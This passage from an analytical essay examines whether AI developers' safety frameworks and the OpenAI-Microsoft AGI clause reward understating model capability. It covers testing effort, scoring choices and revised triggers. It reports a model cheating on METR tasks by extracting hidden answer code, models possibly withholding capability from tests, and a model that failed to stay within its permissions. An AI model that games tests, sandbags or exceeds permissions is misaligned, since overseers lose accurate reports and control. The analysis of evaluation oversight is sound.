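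The official who made the Blackwell claim also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. If that is right, finding no such signs in the released model wouldn't count against the allegation. Settling the question would take purchase records, an inspection of the data centre or a witness. Erben and colleagues suggest monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers to find undeclared training runs, but American and European regulators have little power to do either inside China.

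## Do developers' own safety frameworks reward finding less capability?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each adopted a safety framework under which reaching a capability trigger can be expensive, because the developer may have to add safeguards, restrict who can use the model or delay its release. The same developer designs the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the trigger.

Developers seem to have more to gain than to lose from understating capabilities under their own frameworks. A finding of less capability can spare them demanding requirements, and outsiders rarely see the test records that would expose a wrong finding. A developer that is caught mostly risks embarrassment, although California's SB 53 also forbids large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Few customers want help with biological weapons, so a developer loses little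 by reporting that a model falls below the weapons threshold while advertising it as the best at writing code.

### What a trigger costs and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm, and it requires safeguards during development too, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A Critical finding therefore burdens the company more, because the safeguards are required even if it keeps the model in-house. A group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations, but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

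Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), which covers models from its Google DeepMind laboratory, uses "critical capability levels" as its main triggers. Once a model reaches one, Google needs a safety case (a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) before releasing it. The framework also recommends a level of protection against theft of the model's weights, with the highest level for a model that could do all the work of any Google team working on AI capabilities. Google concedes that such security may slow innovation, but it can accept weaker protection if this matches what other developers give to similar models.

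Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four triggers. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage, and one concerns automating research.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a trigger | Model could replace all the company's researchers | Model could open new routes to severe harm | Model could do the work of any team improving Google's AI |
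| What falls due | More monitoring, security work and alignment testing; a delay only in special cases | Safeguards before release (High) or during development (Critical) | Safety case; recommended level of security |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, on advice from internal safety leaders | An internal governance body |
| Outside check | Mandatory only in some cases | METR, by agreement | At Google's discretion |

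Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer if one of its models has crossed the trigger for automated AI research and the public version of its risk report omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. A finding that no model has crossed the trigger therefore postpones a mandatory review that might have disputed that finding. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, can ask for a review earlier. A plainly false report would also be risky because at least 200 employees see the full version. Anthropic commissions another outside review about once a year, but that review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

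METR (2026), a research group that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of this review, and that both sides understood the review to be about trade secrets. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on private information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

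### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. People generally took this to mean that, at the highest capability thresholds, Anthropic would have to protect its model weights from state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, saw no plausible way to have such protection ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much.

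In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account of the policy change, Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls. This is unusually direct evidence of the incentive, since he advised on how the company carried out the policy. But he was also defending the decision to drop the commitment, which is easier to justify if the old policy was distorting the company's judgement.

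The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second group now includes protection against state-backed hackers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but didn't lower any existing safeguards. Anthropic also began publishing regular risk reports and a list of safety goals that it doesn't treat as binding.

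Suppose that a developer whose model crosses a trigger must add safeguards costing $200 million, and that a commitment to pause would also stop it from releasing new models for a year, at a cost of $20 billion. A finding just below the trigger would save the developer $20.2 billion with the commitment, but only $200 million without it. Karnofsky expects risk reports to be more honest without such commitments for this reason. Removing them also means that a company that frankly reports a dangerous capability is obliged to do less about it.

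Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to delay. It applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the trigger for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. A developer can avoid such a delay by finding less capability in its own model or by giving a higher estimate of its competitors' progress. The higher estimate is probably easier to defend, because nobody outside a rival company knows exactly how far along it is.

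Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers think the company broke its commitments. Whether the old commitment was worth keeping depends largely on whether Anthropic would have honoured it. Karnofsky believes that no leading developer will slow down much on its own under such a policy. The commitment put pressure on the assessments at the highest levels whether or not he is right, but it would have restrained Anthropic only if he is wrong.

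### How hard the testers try

In the earlier example, a model broke into 10% of programs with one attempt each and 65% with ten. Developers have run weaker tests, like the one-attempt version. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed in its policy change log (Anthropic, 2026) that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. It thought there was little risk that the results were substantially too low, and it began to track such gaps.

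The admission gives little sign that Anthropic wanted a low score. Anthropic had also finished a round of tests three days late because its staff were improving their methods, which a developer seeking a low score would have little reason to do. It blamed the policy's three-month testing interval for rushed work and extended the interval to six months.

That revision also removed a rule that gave testers a fixed 1% of compute for elicitation. Testers instead had to match the effort expected of a potential attacker. This is a better standard in principle, since attackers' methods improve. But it is harder to audit, because honest auditors could disagree about how hard a terrorist group would try, whereas they could check the 1% figure from the logs.

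Google recognises that outsiders may work harder than its own testers to bring out a dangerous ability, and it tries to allow for this. It makes an exception for AI research ability, because it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into bringing that out than Google does. It can also judge that ability by how much its models are speeding up its own work. However much effort testers make, a low score isn't conclusive, because tests can miss a capability that a model withholds.

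### How they score the results

METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol produced three very different results from the same set of runs. METR gives a model software tasks that take people from minutes to a day or more, and estimates the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person ten hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, but it also calculated the model's time horizon with cheating attempts counted as successes and with them left out.

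| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

For example, suppose a model tries a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. If testers count the cheating attempts as failures, its success rate is 30% and the task is beyond the model's horizon. If they count them as successes, the rate is 70% and the task is within the horizon. If they leave them out, the rate is 50% and the task is exactly at the horizon.

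If a framework had a trigger at a horizon of 40 hours, the developer could report that the model was far below the trigger, well above it or at nearly seven times the trigger. Each report would accurately describe the runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest would have made it look like an enormous advance.

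None of these treatments is obviously right. Counting a stolen answer as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model may also have been able to work the answer out. Counting it as a success overstates the model's ability as a programmer, because most real work has no hidden answer to steal. But the theft is a relevant skill if the question is whether the model can break into computer systems. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

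METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied. METR's usual method gave the lowest figure, but METR had used the same method for earlier models, and it published all three results. A developer that published only the result it preferred would be understating capability through its choice of test.

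### How much proof a finding needs

Suppose testers estimate a 30% chance that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Based on the same tests, a company that requires safeguards unless it can rule out the danger would add them, while one that requires them only when the danger is more likely than not would do nothing.

Anthropic's trigger for AI research has become harder to reach. From October 2024, its policy required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far below each trigger, so in cases of doubt the model was treated as having reached it. Under the 2026 policy, a model reaches the trigger for automated research if Anthropic *concludes* that it has. Google's corresponding trigger for accelerating AI research applies to a model that "has been used" to make progress substantially faster than in the past, so Google can't declare that a model has reached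 it until the acceleration has happened.

The evidence can be thin, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 under its older policy. The trigger was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. According to the model's system card (a report on its safety tests), Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that the tests could no longer rule out this ability. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff, in which none of the 16 participants thought that three months of work on supporting tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for such a researcher.

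These employees knew the model well, probably better than any outside panel could have, but they worked for the company that would bear the consequences of a "yes". Sixteen is also a small sample. If a sixth of the staff had thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would have contained none of them about 5% of the time. Anthropic admitted its assessments were more subjective than it would have liked.

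Anthropic also did most of the work that the finding might have spared it. Crossing the trigger would have obliged the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. But it had already promised a sabotage risk report for any model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Avoiding that work is therefore unlikely to have been a reason for wanting a negative finding.

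### Which models count

Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. It reassesses a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities that might undermine the earlier safety judgement. A developer could abuse such a rule by making many small updates. Ten updates that each raise a model's score by 4% raise it by 48% in total, although none looks important alone. Google guards against this by comparing each version with the last one it fully assessed, not with the version just before it.

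Anthropic must include a model that only its staff use in a risk report if the model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models. Deciding what counts as significant takes judgment, but the report must in any case include any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5 originally stated that it was not a frontier model, but OpenAI soon removed the statement, as TechCrunch reported at the time. GPT-4.5 did worse than OpenAI's reasoning models on most of the tests in OpenAI's safety framework, so the statement was defensible if "frontier" meant the most capable models. But GPT-4.5 was also OpenAI's largest model, so the statement was misleading if "frontier" meant the largest training runs.

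The label doesn't appear to have exempted OpenAI from any of its own framework's requirements, because the company ran the framework's tests on GPT-4.5 and published the results. OpenAI may have used the label to keep expectations low for a model that was expensive to run and not its best at reasoning. Whatever the reason, readers who took the label to mean that GPT-4.5 was a minor model would have underestimated OpenAI's compute.

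### Whether the trigger stays put

A developer that doesn't want to cross a capability threshold can also change it. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In 2024 the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint that leads to more testing instead, saying it no longer thought such abilities required the stronger safeguards. Google sets alert thresholds below its main thresholds as an early warning. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that it is still far from the main one, Google may raise the alert threshold.

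Anthropic revised its trigger for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. One way to meet the trigger is for AI capabilities to advance at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of AI's own contribution. If normal progress were equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute each year, twice that rate would be two ninefold increases in a year, or 81-fold. The July version clarifies a case that the earlier wording left open. If AI tools double the pace of research while other obstacles halve it, progress stays at ninefold, and Anthropic now says that the trigger has not been met, even if progress would have been far slower without the tools.

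Anthropic argues that the trigger should identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress isn't runaway. This is reasonable, but it means a model could be doing a very large share of Anthropic's research without reaching the trigger.

The change to one of the weapons triggers came closer in time to a decision about a particular model. In March 2025, Anthropic added a trigger for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop such weapons. Under the wording it adopted on 26 May 2026, a model crosses the trigger only if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could make a new type of weapon from start to finish without recruiting one. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) stated that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced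 threat actors" but had not crossed the trigger for new weapons. That finding would have been much harder to defend under the March 2025 wording.

The timing is suspicious, since Anthropic may well have had early results for Mythos 5 when it changed the wording. But after the February rewrite, it had less to gain from staying below the trigger, because crossing it would mainly have required Anthropic to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request and share advice with policymakers. Anthropic also published the revised wording with the changes marked, and a company hiding a capability would have left out the sentence about uplift.

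Some revisions have also made the frameworks stricter. Anthropic added its first trigger for AI research in 2024, and in April 2026 Google added a lower tier of triggers for less severe harm. Triggers written in 2023 were partly guesses about which abilities would matter, so some revision is inevitable. A revision is most suspicious when the developer already has test results for a model close to the trigger, but outsiders usually can't tell when the developer got those results.

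### Declarations that cost something

In May 2025, Anthropic activated a stricter set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4. It hadn't established that the model could help a novice make a chemical or biological weapon, but it could no longer make a good case that it couldn't. Anthropic had to build and run classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), deal with customers whose legitimate requests the classifiers blocked, and tighten security. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes this burden as reasonable. Karnofsky is unsure whether the work on classifiers deserved the priority it got.

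More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite supporting a large laboratory trial. If the model was harmless in this respect, the company erred towards finding too much capability.

Anthropic had also made the safeguards easier to achieve. Eight days before activating them, it changed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer cover theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers in question didn't depend on such theft. A developer that finds a trigger's requirements burdensome can therefore honestly declare that its model has met the trigger and reduce the requirements, so it doesn't need to understate the model's capability.

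OpenAI has made similar declarations. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it treated the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

The second of these led to the complaint mentioned earlier from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group said that a High cybersecurity rating required OpenAI to have safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that its framework required these safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

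*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis that predates the dispute, supports OpenAI on the ambiguity. It lists safeguards against misalignment as a result of a High cybersecurity rating, but only for large-scale use inside the company, and it qualifies this with "probably". Still, OpenAI's reply made the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, which it denied the model had, rather than on the cybersecurity capability it had already declared. If its tests of long-range autonomy were too weak, OpenAI avoided the safeguards by understating the model's capability.

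The complaint also shows a drawback of rating a model High as a precaution. If OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex below High, the Midas Project would have had no grounds for this particular accusation. Other developers might conclude that a lower rating would have spared OpenAI legal trouble.

OpenAI's declaration about a later model, GPT-6 Astra, had greater consequences for the company. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical capability, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of its training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August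 and rated Astra Critical on 1 September. It then gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities.

Karnofsky thinks no developer will slow down by much on its own. OpenAI did stop some of its work in these pauses, but only for two or three weeks, far less than the years he feared for Anthropic.

OpenAI had more reason than usual to be frank, because regulators and reporters were already examining the company after the Hugging Face break-in. If it had called Astra safe and the model had then attacked someone, its reputation would have suffered severely. The declaration is good evidence that a developer will accept real disadvantages when the alternative is worse, but weaker evidence of what it would do without such scrutiny.

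In September, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Reuters report that drew on the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions. This finding concerned the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities, so the decision shows that OpenAI will give up revenue over a bad test result but is weaker evidence of whether it would admit to a dangerous capability.

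#### Are the declarations advertising?

A developer that says its model is dangerously good at hacking is also telling customers that the model is very good with software. In its August announcement, OpenAI reported "significant advancements in agentic coding and cybersecurity", and companies pay a great deal for agentic coding. Limited access can also make a product look more desirable. A warning about biological weapons is a poorer advertisement because hardly any legitimate customer wants that ability, though it may still suggest that the model is good at science.

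One way to judge such a declaration is to compare its cost with its value as publicity. Suppose a High rating would bring a developer $100 million in extra sales but require $50 million of new safeguards and a delay that costs $300 million. A developer with a harmless model would lose $250 million by claiming the rating. If the safeguards are already running because an earlier model needed them, the rating costs almost nothing and the developer gains nearly the full $100 million.

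The first declaration at each level is therefore the most convincing. Anthropic had to get its ASL-3 safeguards working for Claude Opus 4 but could reuse them for later models. Astra, OpenAI's first model at the Critical level, had its training interrupted and its sales restricted. Publicity may have partly offset those losses, but it is unlikely to have been the reason for accepting them.

### Which way do the errors run?

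Outsiders are more likely to notice when a developer overstates a model's capability than when it understates it. If a developer declares a capability as a precaution, the declaration is public, and later research may show that it was too cautious. A developer that wrongly finds a model below a trigger publishes a reassuring system card, and the mistake stays hidden unless somebody tests the model again with more effort. The public record therefore doesn't establish that caution is more common, even though it contains several cautious declarations and no proven case of a developer knowingly hiding that a model had crossed a trigger.

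The record differs by subject. For biological weapons and hacking, Anthropic and OpenAI have both declared capabilities before they had proof. For AI research, developers have tended to settle on the lower finding when in doubt. Anthropic relied on a staff survey when its tests could no longer rule out that a model had reached the threshold, and later raised the threshold. None of the three companies appears to have declared by early October 2026 that a model had reached its threshold for automating AI research, although Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" about a quarter of the company's AI research.

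An incentive to understate capabilities would produce this pattern. Developers can manage weapons risk largely by blocking certain requests, which affects few paying customers. Under Anthropic's old policy, reaching the highest trigger for AI research could have meant a long pause in its main business. But the pattern would also appear if the models were below the triggers for AI research. Those triggers are very high, since a model can help every researcher and still be far from able to replace them all.

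Anthropic's rewrite removed most of the burden of crossing that trigger. If that burden had been the main obstacle to a finding, one would expect Anthropic to declare the capability more readily after February 2026. Instead, it has defined the trigger more narrowly. That fits the view that its models hadn't reached the capability, but this is only a partial test, because crossing the trigger could still bring a mandatory outside review and, if Anthropic were clearly ahead of its rivals, a delay.

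## Which way did the AGI clause push OpenAI and Microsoft?

Finding that a model is highly capable usually costs a developer money under its own safety framework, but under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, such a finding could benefit OpenAI. From 2019 until April 2026, some of Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. OpenAI could reduce those rights by declaring AGI early. The clause therefore gave Microsoft a reason to understate what OpenAI had built and OpenAI a reason to overstate it, though OpenAI also had reasons to say nothing.

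### From a charter to a profit test

OpenAI's charter, first published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the idea from the charter through the companies' later announcements.

In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI (2019) said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could license any given technology but didn't have to. OpenAI reportedly left AGI out of the deal so that a company like Microsoft couldn't misuse it.

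The 2019 announcement also described AGI in more demanding terms than the charter did. An AGI would master a field to the level of a world expert, and would do so in more fields than any one human. A system that did most office jobs slightly better than the people who hold them might meet the charter's definition but would fall well short of the announcement's. The difference didn't matter much while AGI seemed remote, but a contract that depends on AGI needs a definition both sides will apply in the same way.

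A 2023 agreement apparently defined AGI by profit. According to a December 2024 report by The Information, which Willison quotes, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, which came to about $100 billion. This is a poor measure of capability. A system that made great scientific discoveries and gave them away would not qualify, though a chatbot that sold a lot of advertising might.

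But the test protected Microsoft well. In planning documents from early 2023, Microsoft aimed for a $92 billion return on its investment, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). If the test worked as The Information reported, OpenAI couldn't cut Microsoft off until OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay its early investors in full.

Even a profit test leaves room for argument, because it requires a forecast of how much profit a system can generate. A system that earns $10 billion a year would generate $100 billion over ten years, but only $20 billion if a better system replaces it after two. OpenAI would prefer the first calculation if it wanted to declare AGI, and Microsoft would prefer the second. The companies never published the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether it settled how to make the forecast.

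Reports also conflict over how much power OpenAI had. Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) describes a declaration by OpenAI's board and a profit threshold as two separate ways to trigger the clause. Under either trigger, Microsoft could have kept using existing models but risked losing access to later ones. The board had strong leverage over Microsoft if it could declare AGI before OpenAI met the profit threshold, but an early declaration was hardly possible if OpenAI had to meet the threshold first.

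The table shows what an early finding of AGI would have done under each version of the terms. A late finding would have had the opposite effects.

| Terms in force | Who decided | Effect on OpenAI | Effect on Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to October 2025 | OpenAI's board, perhaps subject to a profit test | Gains sole control of later technology | Loses access to later technology |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | An expert panel, once OpenAI had declared AGI | Stops sharing revenue and research methods; escapes exclusivity | Loses those benefits but keeps models and products until 2032 |
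| Since 27 April 2026 | Nobody | No change in payments | No change in payments |

### Why OpenAI might have kept quiet

Under the first version, declaring AGI would have antagonised the company that OpenAI relied on most. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026), and for years it was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI was also negotiating with Microsoft over its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company.

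Microsoft could also have sued. Windows Central suggested it might accuse OpenAI of declaring AGI in bad faith, though the case could have taken a long time. A judge would have had to decide whether a machine was generally intelligent, or at least whether OpenAI's board had honestly believed it was.

Suppose that sole control of its later technology was worth $50 billion to OpenAI, and that a declaration of AGI had a 40% chance of surviving in court. The expected gain was then $20 billion. If a break with Microsoft would have cost OpenAI $30 billion in lost funding and computing, OpenAI would have lost $10 billion on average by making the declaration, even if it believed it had achieved AGI.

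The threat of a declaration could still have been valuable to OpenAI. If Microsoft also valued its access at $50 billion, the 40% chance of losing it was an expected loss of $20 billion, so Microsoft would have conceded a lot to remove the clause. OpenAI's executives reportedly came to see the clause as a way to get a better contract. To use it that way, OpenAI had to keep it plausible that AGI was close without saying that it had arrived.

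The threat would have become more believable as OpenAI found other partners. If a break with Microsoft cost $10 billion instead of $30 billion, OpenAI would have gained $10 billion on average by declaring AGI. Ticong notes that OpenAI was already getting computing power from Oracle by the time the companies renegotiated in October 2025.

#### Musk's allegation

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a rival, argued that the arrangement discouraged OpenAI from declaring that it had reached AGI. In *Complaint*, a lawsuit filed in February 2024, Musk (2024) alleged that Microsoft had helped force out most of OpenAI's board after the board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. According to Musk, the new members lacked expertise in AI and were "ill equipped by design" to judge whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In a passage quoted by the technology writer Siegler, Musk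 predicted that a board under Microsoft's influence would have "every reason to delay" such a finding. If Musk was right, the board had the power to end Microsoft's licence but shared Microsoft's interest in keeping it.

Musk's evidence that OpenAI had AGI to declare was weak. He claimed that GPT-4 was already AGI and cited its exam results, such as a score in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. A model can do very well on exams and still be unable to do a lawyer's job, let alone most economically valuable work. GPT-4 also hadn't shown that it could generate $100 billion in profit.

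Microsoft also reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, which fits poorly with Musk's account that Microsoft controlled the board. Musk had a conflict of interest as well. Siegler thought the argument about OpenAI and Microsoft had some merit, but wouldn't have let Musk decide the matter either. Musk withdrew the complaint in June 2024, before a court ruled on it, and later brought a federal case.

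Microsoft's incentive doesn't seem to have controlled what its staff wrote. In a 2023 passage that Musk quotes, Microsoft researchers called GPT-4 an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Microsoft probably wouldn't have let them publish that if it had been determined to keep people from associating OpenAI's models with AGI. However, the licence presumably covered an incomplete AGI.

#### The unreleased paper

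In June 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had drafted a paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities" but hadn't released it. People familiar with the matter told the magazine that the paper could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI, and so weakened its position against Microsoft. An OpenAI spokesperson said the five levels were an early attempt to classify stages of AI and the document was not a scientific research paper.

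OpenAI had shown its staff a five-level scale in July 2024. The Decoder listed the levels as chatbots, human-level reasoners, agents that can take actions, innovators that can make inventions, and systems that can do the work of an entire organisation. Managers told staff that OpenAI was close to the second level. The Decoder matched the charter's definition of AGI to the fifth level.

If OpenAI had published a paper with the same scale and a similar assessment, Microsoft's lawyers could have quoted it against any declaration of AGI made soon afterwards and asked how a company near Level 2 had reached Level 5 within a year or two. OpenAI would therefore have had a reason to withhold the paper if it thought it might want to claim greater capabilities later. But publication would probably have lowered outsiders' estimates of OpenAI's capabilities, so withholding the paper is hard to count as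 an understatement.

OpenAI may also have shelved the paper because it wasn't good enough. There was no agreed way to draw up such a scale. Google DeepMind had published a quite different one, which, as Fortune (2024) pointed out, didn't mention doing the work of an organisation. The press had already described OpenAI's levels in 2024, so OpenAI would have kept little secret by holding back the paper, although a formal publication would have been harder to disown than press reports.

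#### Nadella sets a higher bar

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had a clear interest in a demanding definition of AGI. In a February 2025 podcast interview, he called self-declared AGI milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking", Tangermann reported for Futurism. He said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10%.

An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and one growing at 10% doubles in about seven. AI could become capable of most jobs long before it raised growth to 10%, because companies would need years to reorganise and build data centres. A contract that used Nadella's benchmark would probably have kept Microsoft's licence running well after OpenAI met its charter's definition of AGI.

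His remark is weak evidence that the clause affected what he said. Someone protecting that licence would be expected to say the same thing, but many people with no stake in the contract also distrust companies that assess their own work. He was also as dismissive of Microsoft claiming AGI as of anyone else doing so.

OpenAI had doubts about the term too. Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, according to The Decoder, two months before OpenAI signed another contract that depended on it. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later said they aimed to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would define what that meant when the time came. Leaving a term undefined helps a company that may later want to claim or deny that it has achieved it.

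### The expert panel

On 28 October 2025, the companies announced new terms alongside OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI (2025) would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would then have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. Three other benefits still depended on the panel:

- Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would continue until the panel verified AGI.
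- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. These covered models meant only for research or internal use.
- Its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, including the exclusive right to host OpenAI's models for software developers, would last until AGI.

Microsoft now had much less to lose from a finding of AGI. It also received a stake of about 27% in OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion, which gave it a reason to welcome one. Suppose OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion a year in shared revenue, and the panel verified AGI two years earlier than it otherwise would have. Microsoft would lose $20 billion but indirectly recover $5.4 billion of that through its stake, for a net loss of $14.6 billion. If investors also valued OpenAI 10% more highly because of the achievement, Microsoft's stake would gain $13.5 billion,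 which would nearly cancel the loss.

The terms also created a private compute threshold. Microsoft could now pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models had to stay under compute limits. OpenAI said only that these limits were much higher than the compute used for the leading models of the time. A Microsoft team close to a limit would have had the same reason to undercount its FLOP as a developer close to the EU's threshold, though it would have been reporting to a business partner instead of a regulator. Since the limits applied only until AGI was declared, Microsoft would also have gained something from an early declaration.

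Another term allowed OpenAI to release the weights of models that met "requisite capability criteria". The companies didn't publish the criteria. If the criteria set a maximum capability level, OpenAI would have had a reason to report low scores for any model whose weights it wanted to release.

#### What the panel could check

The panel would have made it much harder for OpenAI to escape its obligations by declaring AGI prematurely. Suppose OpenAI would gain $20 billion if the panel agreed with it and lose $5 billion, mostly in reputation, if the panel refused. It would expect to benefit from declaring AGI whenever it saw more than a 20% chance of the panel agreeing. That is a low threshold, but without the panel the board could have declared AGI regardless of what experts thought.

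The panel was a check on overclaiming, however, and did almost nothing about understatement. Under the published terms, its work began only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so if OpenAI built a system that met the definition and kept quiet, the panel would have had nothing to verify. The announcement didn't mention any way for Microsoft or the panel to start the process. Microsoft would rarely have wanted to, because it kept more of its rights while AGI was undeclared.

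OpenAI had a financial reason to announce AGI promptly, since every year of delay meant another year of sharing revenue. In the earlier example, each year would have cost it $10 billion. A developer that hides its capabilities from a regulator to avoid compliance costs faces no such expense.

The panel's judgement would also have depended on its members and on the definition of AGI they applied, neither of which the companies announced. The panel would have studied a system's abilities if the test was whether it could outperform people at most economically valuable work, but sales forecasts if the test was whether it could generate $100 billion. It would probably also have relied on OpenAI for test results and access to the model.

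OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement on 27 February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026), but they still didn't disclose the definition. They issued the statement on the day that Amazon announced a large investment in OpenAI, to assure people that the Amazon deal didn't affect their own agreement.

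### What changed in April 2026

The clause lasted only two more months. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage would stay the same, but the total would be capped, reportedly at $38 billion, according to GeekWire, a technology news site. Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence to models and products until 2032, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft (2026) published the same terms.

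Neither announcement mentioned AGI. Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was dead, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts, read the phrase the same way. They are almost certainly right about the revenue share and exclusivity, which had been the most valuable terms still tied to AGI. The announcements didn't cover what happened to Microsoft's rights to research methods or the limits on its compute, so some smaller terms may still depend on AGI.

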